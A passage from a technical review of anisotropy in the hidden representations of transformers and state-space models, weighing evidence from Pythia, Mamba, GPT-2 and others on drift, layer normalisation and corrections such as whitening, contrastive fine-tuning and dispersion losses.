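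Godey and colleagues then measured five image networks that they classed as convolutional. ResNet-50 was anisotropic, although less so at deeper layers, and the other four (EfficientNet, CvT, ConvNeXt and VAN) were mostly isotropic. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which removes drift directly by subtracting each coordinate's average over a batch of images. ConvNeXt doesn't use it but was still mostly isotropic. Like most transformers, ConvNeXt is trained with AdamW, so this optimiser doesn't always produce a cone.

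The contrast between the two groups is not clear-cut. CvT's paper presents it as a vision transformer with added convolutions, so it belongs with MiT as a network that uses attention and has little or no cone. Convolutional networks can have cones, since Liang and colleagues' trained ResNet had a mean cosine of 0.56. This doesn't contradict Godey and colleagues' results, because Liang and colleagues measured one final vector per image from a smaller ResNet, whereas Godey and colleagues flattened all the positions in a layer into one long vector.

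For ViT, the geometry also seems to depend on which vectors are measured and how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.47 between the final outputs of a ViT trained as part of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. That is a clear cone, but the other study found low values for a similar architecture, which should not happen if attention alone determined the geometry.

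Even without these exceptions, the survey could only show that anisotropy is common, not that it is inherent to attention. Its criterion was also lenient, since it counted a model as anisotropic if just one layer was. MiT is a counterexample to the claim that every trained transformer develops a high mean cosine, though its variance could still be uneven. The published abstract says that anisotropy "might actually be inherent" to transformers, while another version of the paper drops the "might".

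The survey contains little about whether drift causes anisotropy. In 2023, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* reported that drift explained the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not that of image transformers. The 2024 paper reports nearly the opposite. Both papers rely on rank correlations across each model's layers, which are unstable when there are few layers.

### Does sharp attention need a cone?

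Godey and colleagues also suggested why training might favour a cone. A model often needs to attend sharply to a few tokens, which requires large differences between attention scores. If the queries and keys each drift away from the origin, their dot products can grow, which can make attention sharper.

They first tested this in the untrained BERT block. As they lengthened the vector added to every token, the scores moved away from zero, the highest attention weights rose and the lowest fell. The effect was weak when the added vector was short. They then used 128 samples of Wikipedia text to follow queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in similar directions, typically in the first layers, or in opposite directions, typically in the last. Meanwhile, attention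 became sharper in every layer.

This alignment is unlikely to be due to chance. Each head has 64 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.125. The pattern also appeared in models trained from other random initializations.

The explanation has a gap, however, because a large dot product between the average query and the average key does not itself make attention sharper. Write each query as an average q̄ plus an individual part q_i, and each key as k̄ plus k_j. Leaving out the constant scaling, the score is

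(q̄ + q_i)·(k̄ + k_j) = q̄·k̄ + q_i·k̄ + q̄·k_j + q_i·k_j.

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The alignment of q̄ with k̄ affects only the first term, so raising q̄·k̄ from 0 to 100 doesn't change any attention weight.

A drift in the queries can still affect attention through the third term, q̄·k_j, which raises the scores of the same keys for every query. This accounts for the result in the untrained block, where a longer shared vector amplified the differences between keys. It also suggests a feedback loop in which the drift makes all tokens attend to the same few tokens, so that all tokens receive similar updates, which add to the drift. Aligned averages could indicate this loop if the keys vary most along the direction of their drift, but Godey and colleagues did not separate the terms.

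The cancellation holds for BERT, which adds position vectors at the input. Many newer models, including Pythia and Llama, instead rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The product of the averages then varies with the distance between two tokens, so drift could help such a model attend to tokens at a particular distance. Sharp attention doesn't require drift in either design, because large individual parts can produce large differences through the fourth term.

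### Transformers and state-space models

State-space models provide a more direct comparison because they do the same task without attention. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz paired Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters, and Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion. They took about 500,000 hidden states per layer from 1,500 educational web texts. The state-space models had a higher effective rank in all but the final layers, as well as a higher IsoScore and a lower first-component share. Llama 3 and Qwen2 resembled the other transformers. The Pythia and Mamba measurements varied by about 1% or less across five different samples of text, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

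The pairs share a tokenizer, and Pythia and Mamba also share a training dataset, which rules out differences in token frequency as the cause for those two. But their architectures differ in more than attention. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia at this size and no separate feedforward layers, and feedforward layers can also produce a drift.

A few extremely long vectors could also account for much of the gap, because they can dominate the first-component share. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found very long first-token vectors in two other sizes of Pythia, in the layers where many tokens attended to the first token. First tokens make up 0.3% of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's sample, which could be enough. In that case, attention would still be involved, but we would learn little about ordinary tokens from the result.

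This problem affects Hoang and colleagues' measurements less, because one long vector has little effect on the average cosine among 2,000 tokens. All their models were trained on the same dataset. Through most layers, tokens in the same context were much more alike in the transformers than in the Mamba models. The average cosine was about 0.9 in GPT-Neo and 0.7 in Pythia, compared with 0.3 in Mamba2 and 0.1 in Mamba. Near the output, however, both transformers fell to about 0.3 and Mamba rose to 0.7.

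Mamba's design suggests a reason. Each layer multiplies its recurrent output, coordinate by coordinate, by a gate computed from the current token, so the updates can differ even if the recurrent state is much the same for all tokens. Hoang and colleagues offer a theorem instead, but it concerns how far a layer moves each vector, not how similar the vectors become. They also replace the nonlinear function with a straight line, which removes the effect that Liang and colleagues found.

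State-space models can still have a shared offset, which the first-component share and IsoScore can't detect. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) examined a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Its raw recurrent states, before the gate and the output matrix, had a mean cosine of 0.9999 between sentences. This shows that a very narrow cone can form without attention, as does the cone Ethayarajh found in ELMo. It is unclear how much of the Mamba cone reaches the outputs, because the paper's figures for averaged outputs after the gate and the matrix conflict. The mean cosine was 0.9966 on a standard set of sentence pairs but 0.453 among ten unrelated sentences.

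The hybrid model Jamba2 allows attention and Mamba layers to be compared within one network, with the same data, optimiser and training run. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the first-component share rose and effective rank fell after each attention layer, and that the following Mamba layers gradually reversed both changes. This is the best evidence that attention itself contributes, because differences between whole models cannot explain the result. However, it comes from only one model, and the Mamba layers may have learned to compensate for the attention layers.

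The falling effective rank also makes it more likely that their statement about a rising IsoScore is a mistake. For Jamba2, their figure caption mentions only the first-component share, so it doesn't show whether the statement is wrong.

The uneven variance doesn't seem to reduce how much information the vectors hold. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained small networks to compress each layer's hidden states to between 64 and 512 numbers and then reconstruct them. They replaced one token's hidden state with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The changes were similar in Pythia and Mamba, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. Excluding that layer, the correlation between the two models' layer-by-layer results was 0.86 with 64 numbers and 0.91 with 512. A stricter statistic, which also penalises differences in level, was lower, at 0.64 and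 0.83.

They also trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the hidden states. Removing the leading principal components reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures. The dominant direction in the transformers therefore accounts for much of the variance but does not hold a correspondingly large share of the facts.

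## Are some transformers isotropic?

Several language models have nearly isotropic vectors after the final layer normalisation, but the residual stream of the same model can still form a narrow cone. The large Pythia models, the best-known apparent exception to anisotropy, seem to follow this pattern.

### The claim about Pythia

Machina and Mercer reported that the large Pythia models are isotropic. They also followed Pythia models through training, and concluded that anisotropy doesn't develop in the way earlier theories describe and that training had adjusted the final layer normalisation of the large models towards isotropy.

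*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* reports that the earlier work used mean cosine and the partition-function score I to examine last-layer vectors and output embeddings. It reports two of the same findings in its own small models, whose last-layer vectors have low cosines and whose output embeddings mostly score about 0.5 on I. Since an isotropic set would score close to 1, the case for isotropy is stronger for the last-layer vectors than for the output embeddings.

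The Pythia family is a useful test of the theories because every size was trained on the same text in the same order, so token frequencies are identical across the family. EleutherAI's *Pythia-12B* model card lists eight sizes, from 70 million parameters (6 layers, width 512) to 12 billion (36 layers, width 5,120), all trained with batches of 2 million tokens. Gao and colleagues' theory of rare tokens should apply to all eight models, as should the common enemy effect, which Biś, Podkorytov and Liu proposed in *Too Much in Common*. If only the large models are isotropic, something that changes with size must also matter.

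Width or depth could explain the difference between model sizes, but so could the learning rate, which EleutherAI lowered from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. Adam's steps are proportional to the learning rate, so the larger models' embeddings had less opportunity to drift. Comparing sizes can't separate the effects of width, depth and learning rate.

Isotropic hidden states support Machina and Mercer's view that theories mainly about the output embeddings are insufficient, but they don't refute those theories.

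### What layer normalisation can do to a cone

In symbols, layer normalisation changes coordinate k of a vector x to

LN(x)_k = g_k (x_k − x̄)/s + b_k,

where x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of that vector's own coordinates, and g_k and b_k are the learned gain and offset. Each part of the formula affects the measures differently:

| Step | Effect on mean cosine | Effect on variance measures |
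|---|---|---|
| Subtract x̄ | Removes any drift shared equally by all coordinates | Removes variance along the same diagonal |
| Divide by s | None, because cosine ignores length | Stops a few very long vectors from dominating |
| Multiply by g_k | Reduces a drift concentrated in a few coordinates | Reduces variance concentrated in a few coordinates |
| Add b_k | Can cancel any remaining drift | None |

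Dividing by s alone can have a large effect. In the earlier example of one very long vector per 1,000 tokens, a single direction held 91% of the variance. If all the vectors have the same length, that direction holds only about 0.2%, assuming a width of 768.

The offset removes a drift completely if each b_k is the negative of the average value that coordinate k would otherwise have. A partial match can still lower the mean cosine a great deal, because mean cosine depends on the squared length of the drift. If the mean cosine is 0.8 before the offset, cancelling half the drift lowers it to 0.5, cancelling three quarters lowers it to 0.2, and cancelling nine tenths lowers it to 0.04.

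Nothing in the training loss rewards isotropy directly, however. The final offset is part of every last hidden state, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients on those states:

∂L/∂b = Σ_i (P_i − N_i) e_i.

Here e_i is the output embedding of token i, N_i is the number of times the token occurs in the training text, and P_i is the total probability the model gives it over all predictions. The offset stops changing when the model's overestimates and underestimates of N_i, weighted by the embeddings, cancel out. Training therefore adjusts the offset to get the overall token frequencies right, and any isotropy is only a by-product.

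This suggests one possible reason why size matters. If all the gains are 1 and the offsets are small, a normalised vector has a length of about √d, which is 23 at a width of 512 and 72 at a width of 5,120. If representing token frequencies takes a shared component of length 10 at either width, the mean cosine would be about 0.2 in the narrow model but only 0.02 in the wide one. The learned gains also change these lengths, so this explanation is only a possibility.

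Normalisation can also affect the residual stream that it reads from. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaced the normalisation layers of GPT-2 models with linear functions, one at a time, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. In ordinary GPT-2, the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long at layer 2 of the smallest model, layer 3 of the medium one and layers 7 to 13 of the largest, then shrinks again in the last layers. This growth disappeared in the models without layer normalisation. The experiment shows that normalisation contributes to uneven variance, but does not show that it contributes to drift.

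### Inside a large Pythia model

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared Pythia-6.9B with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. All three have a width of 4,096. They took the last token's hidden state from each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and computed the mean cosine at each layer. It was about 0.8 in Pythia and about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, and it changed little from layer to layer. They left the last layer out of this comparison because the final layer normalisation drastically alters its vectors.

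So the residual stream of a large Pythia model does form a cone, and a much narrower one than in two popular transformers from other families. A mean cosine of 0.8 implies a shared offset about twice as long as the part that differs between tokens, while 0.2 implies an offset only half as long as that part. All these values could be too high if many prompts ended in the same token, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because all three models were run on the same prompts.

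The vectors also grew longer from layer to layer in all three models. Since Pythia's mean cosine stayed about the same, its shared offset must have grown roughly in proportion. If the offset had entered only at the input, it would have shrunk relative to the vectors as the layers added other components, so Pythia's layers must keep adding to it.

These results help to reconcile Machina and Mercer with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who found Pythia's residual stream far less isotropic than Mamba's. Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to the final normalisation, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream throughout the model. The papers also use different measures. One uses mean cosine, and the other uses mostly centred measures of variance, which ignore drift.

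The difference in measures alone could allow both results to be true. But the layer must matter too, because Schulte and Rügamer used mean cosine and still found a cone. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results also suggest that the layer matters, since Mamba's advantage in effective rank disappeared in the final layers.

They describe Pythia as less anisotropic than other transformers, citing Machina and Mercer, but more anisotropic than state-space models. The comparison with other transformers is doubtful for the residual stream, where Pythia's drift was much stronger than Llama's or Mistral's.

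*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes the list of hidden states that a standard library returns for Pythia. A model with 24 layers yields 25 entries, from the input embeddings to the state just before the output layer. The last entry is taken after the final normalisation, so the list omits the raw output of the last block. Someone who plots all 25 entries as layers will see an abrupt change at the end and can't tell whether the last block or the normalisation caused it.

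Researchers could settle this by comparing the mean cosine for the same tokens in one large Pythia model immediately before and after the final normalisation. A fall from about 0.8 to nearly 0 would show that both papers are right, but about different vectors. If the cosine were already near 0 before the normalisation, the last block would have removed the drift, and the final layer normalisation could not be the main reason for the isotropy. Adding the gains and the offset in separate steps would show which of them lowered the cosine. Computing IsoScore for the same vectors, excluding each text's first token, would show whether the variance is also spread evenly across dimensions.

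### How the geometry develops during training

Across Pythia's checkpoints, anisotropy did not simply build up gradually, as it should have if the small pushes on rare tokens explained everything. In Pythia-1.4B, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that IsoScore and the first-component share moved steadily towards their final values and had mostly settled after a quarter of training, but effective rank rose at first and then fell. The model's local structure settled much earlier. After only 5,000 steps, or about 4% of training, the nearest neighbours of its tokens matched those in Mamba about as well as they ever would.

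Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo models, another openly released family, with 1 to 7 billion. They found the same three phases in all of them, starting with a rapid collapse that began while the learning rate was still increasing and later reversed. The reversal is hard to explain by a push that always acts in the same direction. But effective rank also depends on the spread of variance, so it doesn't track drift alone.

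The smallest models can also collapse late in training. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that the effective rank of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model's output embeddings dropped sharply near the end, as the model's predictions got worse. This late decline, called saturation, affects Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters.

### Other candidates

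*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports strong last-layer anisotropy in the smallest GPT-2 but not in OPT-125M. These two models have almost the same architecture: 12 layers, a width of 768, learned position vectors, and one table for both input and output embeddings. The difference in their last layers therefore probably comes from training. Since the two models have the same width, width also can't be the whole explanation for the difference between small and large Pythia models.

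*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* studied 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. All had low cosines between the last-layer vectors of different texts. Changing the batch size from 32 to 512 hardly affected these cosines, and changing the weight decay had little effect except at one model size. Output embeddings varied much more. Models with low weight decay had the least isotropic output embeddings by the score I, yet their hidden states had the lowest cosines. This is further evidence that the geometry of one set of vectors doesn't determine that of the other.

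These models use RMSNorm, which has gains but no offset, so they can't cancel a drift the way Pythia can. Either the drift was already small before the final normalisation, or it was concentrated in a few coordinates that the gains could shrink. The paper's last-layer measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

Larger recent models also become more isotropic near the output. Mean cosine similarity falls sharply there in BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, and *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* found the same in Gemma 3. The final normalisation may account for part of this fall. But OPT and Qwen3 have very narrow cones earlier in the network, so a low value in the last layer is weak evidence about the other layers.

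Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are better candidates for isotropy inside the residual stream, with mean cosines of only about 0.2. But at a width of 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016, so a mean of 0.2 is still far from isotropic and the vectors form a wide cone. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that the variance of Llama 3 was about as uneven as that of other transformers.

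Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 all use RMSNorm, but Qwen3 and SmolLM3 have very narrow cones. This counts against RMSNorm as the reason Llama and Mistral have less drift. RMSNorm was a plausible reason because it has no offset to remove a drift before each layer reads the residual stream, so training might avoid creating one.

Rudman and colleagues found low mean cosines in older transformers and concluded that such models don't necessarily occupy a narrow cone. But measured by IsoScore, the models were still anisotropic, because they used very few dimensions, about as few in early layers as in late ones.

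### Could Pythia's design explain its isotropy?

Pythia differs from GPT-2 mainly in rotating queries and keys to represent positions, running attention and the feedforward layer in parallel, and keeping separate tables for input and output embeddings.

Rotary position embeddings remove one possible source of drift. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every input, and if those vectors have a nonzero average, all tokens share that average. But Qwen3 also uses rotary embeddings and its representations still form a cone, so rotary embeddings don't prevent one.

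In a parallel block, attention and the feedforward layer read the same vector, and the model adds their updates. In a sequential block, the feedforward layer reads the vector after attention has changed it, so it can counteract an offset from attention in the same block. A parallel block has to leave this correction to the next block. The parallel design might therefore increase drift, if it affects drift at all.

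Razzhigaev and colleagues found the bell-shaped curve in decoders including GPT-J and Falcon-7B, which combine rotary positions with parallel blocks. A summary by AIRI, the institute of several of the researchers, puts the first component's share of the variance close to 1 in the central layers of all the decoders. These two features therefore don't reliably prevent uneven variance, although a few very long vectors could account for values this high.

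Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk pointed to the separate tables. But OPT-125M uses a single table and also lacks strong anisotropy in its last layer, so separate tables are not necessary to avoid it, though they could still help.

Only one of these comparisons changes a single feature of Pythia. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* compared the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with a matched OLMo-style model that ran attention and the feedforward layer in sequence rather than in parallel. The sequential model showed neither the late drop in effective rank nor the decline in prediction. The paper suggests that parallel attention may contribute to the collapse, in which case parallel attention would be a cause of anisotropy, not isotropy.

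This evidence is limited to the output embeddings of one pair of tiny models. Training settings can also produce a low rank without the parallel design. The sequential model's effective rank fell much further when it trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, although its predictions did not get worse. None of these studies changed only the rotary positions or only the embedding tables, and none retrained a large Pythia model with one feature altered.

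### What one counterexample would prove

An isotropic trained model is not evidence against the claim that transformers are anisotropic *before training*, because training can remove the initial anisotropy. Only measurements of untrained networks can test that claim.

The claim that any successful training produces anisotropy is the most vulnerable to a counterexample. The large Pythia models refute the claim that every transformer has a high mean cosine, but only for last-layer vectors after normalisation. Pythia-6.9B still easily meets Godey and colleagues' criterion for the model as a whole, which is a high mean cosine in at least one layer. The image model MiT is a better counterexample to the claim that every transformer's representations lie in a cone. No one has yet shown a language model that combines a low mean cosine with even variance in every layer of its residual stream.

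The weakest reading is that anisotropy is common in practice but avoidable. Pythia's final normalisation supports this reading less than it might seem to, because it resembles centring the vectors of a finished model. OPT-125M and the OLMo-style models show that training a transformer on text doesn't have to produce a strong last-layer cone, but they don't show that the cone inside the residual stream is avoidable.

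## Can the cone be removed, and does the model suffer?

Testing whether a transformer can work without the cone requires changing how it is trained. Correcting a trained model's vectors can still show whether the cone interferes with a particular use of them, and many claims that anisotropy is harmful are based on such corrections.

### Corrections after training

The correction that Mu and Viswanath proposed for word vectors subtracts the mean μ and then removes what remains along the K leading principal components u_1, …, u_K:

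v′ = v − μ − Σ (u_k·(v − μ)) u_k.

The first step removes drift and the second removes the most uneven part of the variance. The leading components largely reflect word frequency, so removing them should make cosine similarity a better measure of similarity in meaning, as *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains.

Whitening keeps every direction but gives them all the same variance. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies it to sentence vectors with the formula

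x′ = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2),

where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances along them. Multiplying by U expresses the centred vector in principal components, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each component by its standard deviation. The result has an IsoScore of 1 and a mean cosine of about 0. The shifted and stretched sets, for example, both become the same kind of round cloud. This is guaranteed only for the vectors that supplied the mean and the variances, so vectors from a different kind of text could still be off-centre.

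Whitening also magnifies noise. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, whitening stretches that direction 100 times. Keeping only the leading components avoids this and shortens the vectors. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which uses whitening to choose training examples, notes that the shorter vectors take less storage and in many cases improve retrieval. Mu and Viswanath's method discards the leading directions that shortened whitening keeps, yet both methods can help, probably because both stop a few directions from dominating the cosine.

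Neither centring nor full whitening changes what a linear classifier can learn from the vectors. Both are reversible, so for any classifier on the original vectors there is one on the corrected vectors that gives identical scores. The corrections can affect methods that use the vectors' directions unadjusted, such as ranking texts by cosine similarity. For example, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2025) improved semantic code search with a modified form of whitening that controls how isotropic the result is. Rudman and Eickhoff point out that studies of removing leading components have mostly tested word similarity, which gives an incomplete picture of whether isotropy is useful.

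### Contrastive fine-tuning

Another approach is to train the finished model a little further, so that it spreads its sentence vectors itself. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, passed each sentence through BERT twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the values inside the network during training, made the two vectors h_i and h_i⁺ slightly different. The loss for sentence i was

ℓ_i = −log [exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ)],

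where j runs over the sentences in the batch and τ is a constant. Minimising this loss pulls the two versions of a sentence together and pushes different sentences apart.

Without labelled sentence pairs, the average rank correlation with human ratings across seven sentence-similarity datasets was 76.3 out of 100, which was 4.2 points above the best earlier result. Earlier corrections such as whitening had therefore averaged at most about 72. Training on labelled pairs, while also pushing contradictory sentences apart, raised the average to 81.6.

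Gao, Yao and Chen argue that the pushing also flattens the singular values. With many sentences, the part of the loss that pushes vectors apart has a lower bound proportional to Σ_i Σ_j h_i·h_j. This double sum depends only on the mean vector, so the bound reflects only drift and would already be zero for the stretched set. But the loss itself penalises uneven variance, because the exponential also contains squared cosines, which are smallest on average when the variance is even.

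Spreading the vectors out was not enough to make them useful. In one variant, both passes over a sentence used the same dropout mask, so the two vectors were already identical and training could not bring them closer. The sentence vectors still became much more uniformly spread, but sentences with similar meanings also moved apart, and the score on one development set was 43.6, compared with 82.5 for the standard method.

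*CSE-SFP* (2025) found that contrastive training also reduces anisotropy in Mistral-7B, a much larger model. *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation* (2022) adjusts the singular values directly. Its method beat SimCSE on four of seven similarity datasets and lost on three, and the two averages were nearly equal (73.8 and 73.9). This suggests that much of the improvement on similarity tasks comes from spreading the representations more evenly, provided the method preserves their meaning.

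### Forcing isotropy during fine-tuning

The gains largely disappear on other tasks. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues tested three corrections in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2022). The first was the 2019 penalty on cosines between output embeddings. The second, spectrum control, pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a chosen, slowly falling curve. The third trains an invertible network to map hidden states onto an isotropic normal distribution.

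Researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and ran each experiment three times. Only two of about 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and chance alone would produce two or three.

Spectrum control hurt performance the most. On two of the tasks, the models gave the same answer to every input. In translation, it raised an isotropy score for the output embeddings from 0.88 to 1.00, but BLEU fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. In summarisation, ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell by less than one point.

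Ding and colleagues infer a trade-off between isotropy and performance. Only spectrum control is informative about this, because the other two methods barely changed the isotropy score in translation and summarisation. But spectrum control imposes a new structure on a matrix that the rest of the model has already adapted to. The loss in performance may come from that disruption, and we can't infer from it how a model would perform if its output embeddings had been isotropic from the start.

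Rudman and Eickhoff tried changing isotropy in both directions. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term to the ordinary loss L_CE:

L = L_CE + λ(1 − IsoScore*).

I-STAR rewards even variance when λ is positive and uneven variance when λ is negative. The study tested it by fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, with five runs for each setting. With a negative λ, the average score beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 cases, tied in one and was lower in five. No gain exceeded 1.25 points. I-STAR also had 12 combinations of extra settings to choose from, which may account for some of these small gains.

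The trend across values of λ is more convincing, since higher isotropy usually went with lower scores. It was clearest for question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity, while ALBERT showed no strong trend on two tasks. The sentence similarity result is consistent with the results for whitening, because a fine-tuned model predicts the rating through a trained output layer and doesn't depend on the raw cosine.

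Penalising drift didn't help either. A penalty on mean cosine similarity in the last layer gave lower scores than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 cases. However, the 2019 penalty on output embeddings had improved translation in a model trained from scratch. The effect may depend on when the penalty is applied and to which vectors.

Rudman and Eickhoff conclude that anisotropy is essential for good performance on such tasks. Their experiments can't establish this, because every model started out anisotropic and had only a few passes over the data to adapt. They acknowledge this and suggest using I-STAR during pre-training. Their penalty also pools the hidden states from all layers, so a difference between the means of two layers counts as uneven variance. The pooled score can therefore change without any single layer becoming more or less isotropic.

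### The argument from clusters

Mickus and colleagues offer a reason why classification might favour anisotropy. Suppose that we have N labelled vectors in d dimensions and have rotated the axes to the principal components. The variance along axis i can then be written in terms of distances between pairs:

V_i = (1/2N²) Σ_x Σ_y (x_i − y_i)².

IsoScore depends only on the angle between the list of variances V and the list (1, …, 1). The cosine of that angle is

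cos(V, 1) = Σ V_i / (√d ‖V‖).

The numerator is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of vectors. They infer that isotropy requires every pair to be as far apart as possible. Good clusters, however, require vectors with the same label to be close together and vectors with different labels to be far apart. The two goals therefore conflict for pairs with the same label, and both can be met in full only if no two vectors share a label.

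The last step concerns linear classifiers, which multiply a vector by one weight vector per label and pick the label with the highest score. Mickus and colleagues show that the training objective is best met when all vectors with the same label are at a single point, the tightest possible cluster. Training a linear classifier should therefore make the vectors less isotropic.

The inference from the numerator is weak because, as they acknowledge, it ignores ‖V‖ in the denominator. Doubling all distances multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the score doesn't change. Isotropy therefore requires even variance, not large distances, so the conflict is unavoidable only when there are few labels.

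The argument fits the split between tasks reasonably well. Similarity and retrieval need a graded ranking, which sharp clusters would disrupt, while sorting texts into a few groups benefits from clusters. *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023), which Mickus and colleagues cite, found that highly anisotropic representations gave high-quality text clusters. This is direct evidence that anisotropy isn't always a defect. But the argument applies to linear classifiers and the vectors they take as input, so it doesn't explain a cone in the middle layers of a language model.

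### Training with a dispersion loss

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed how the language model itself was trained. They first measured the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens within each of 100 Wikipedia excerpts, layer by layer. In the smallest GPT-2, the cosines rose with depth until almost all were close to 1. In the largest GPT-2 and in Qwen3-32B, they stayed moderate or rose and then gradually fell. The same relation to model size appeared in the Qwen1, Qwen2.5 and BLOOM families, and with medical texts, film reviews and question-answering passages.

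To rule out other differences between models, they trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each and varied only the width of the feedforward layers. The larger models again showed less alignment. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, were no better than their ordinary counterparts.

They also followed Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from its random starting weights to the end of pre-training. The cosines rose most consistently with depth at the start of training, but this trend weakened and eventually reversed. The initial pattern agrees with the high similarity that Hoang and colleagues found within texts in an untrained GPT-Neo. On this evidence, the architecture makes representations tend to align at first, and training counteracts this.

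The main measure, however, is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its mean cosine, which doesn't depend on how high the cosines are. A model whose mean cosine rose steadily with depth from 0.10 to 0.12 would score 1, and one whose mean cosine fell steadily from 0.99 to 0.95 would score −1, although the second has a far narrower cone. Liu and colleagues also report average cosines for the last few layers, which show the same relation to size, but less clearly. A falling rank correlation is compatible with Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that the variance of two other models became more uneven during training.

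The dispersion loss acts on the angle θ_ij between two tokens of the same text:

L_disp = log Σ_{i≠j} exp(−θ_ij/(πτ)), with L = L_train + λ L_disp.

With τ = 1, a pair of vectors pointing the same way adds 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair adds 0.61 and an opposite pair adds 0.37. Lowering the loss therefore spreads the vectors out. Liu and colleagues summed the loss over all layers and weighted it by λ = 0.1.

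They then trained four existing models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with and without the extra term. The table shows average scores on ten language-understanding benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

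In GPT-2, ordinary training left the alignment almost unchanged, while the dispersion loss reduced it substantially and added 3 to 5% to the training time. The loss helped more in the later layers, where alignment is strongest, than in the earlier ones. This is some evidence that the benchmark gains came from the change in geometry.

The gains are small. GPT-2 gained 0.66 points, about a fifth of the original gap between it and GPT-2 medium. The six other settings of λ and τ gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the best setting was chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. Periodically resetting the input embeddings, a method not designed to change the geometry, did almost as well on GPT-2. A variant that pushed vectors apart by distance instead of angle cut Qwen3-1.7B's score to 46.22, so some ways of spreading vectors seriously harm performance.

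Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. With the dispersion loss, the average benchmark score rose from 34.84 to 36.01; six benchmarks improved and four declined. Most of the increase came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which rose by 7.4 points. Without it, the average gain was about 0.5. On the paper's project page (2026), they call the dispersion loss more exploratory than the findings about alignment and say that its gains are hard to separate from noise without formal tests.

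Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that models with a higher average cosine distance between hidden states tended to have lower perplexity, in Llama, Qwen and other families. Model size could explain that correlation, but when they added a term to the training loss that pushed hidden states apart, perplexity improved.

### Removing outlier dimensions

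Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained transformers without extreme coordinates by changing two things. The first was the softmax in attention, to which they added a 1:

weight_i = exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j)).

Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant, and in decoders the spare weight usually goes to the first token. With the new formula, a head's weights can add up to almost 0. If four tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, for a total of 1, while the new formula gives them a total of 0.026.

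The second change was an optimiser called OrthoAdam. It applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back. Adam's per-coordinate rescaling then no longer favours the coordinates in which the model stores its hidden states.

In a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token and from 352 to 3.0 for all other tokens. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the standard model, so a model of this size can predict well without extreme coordinates.

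Both models also used a normalisation layer with one gain for all coordinates. Tests on a model with 130 million parameters, all with the new softmax, show why this matters:

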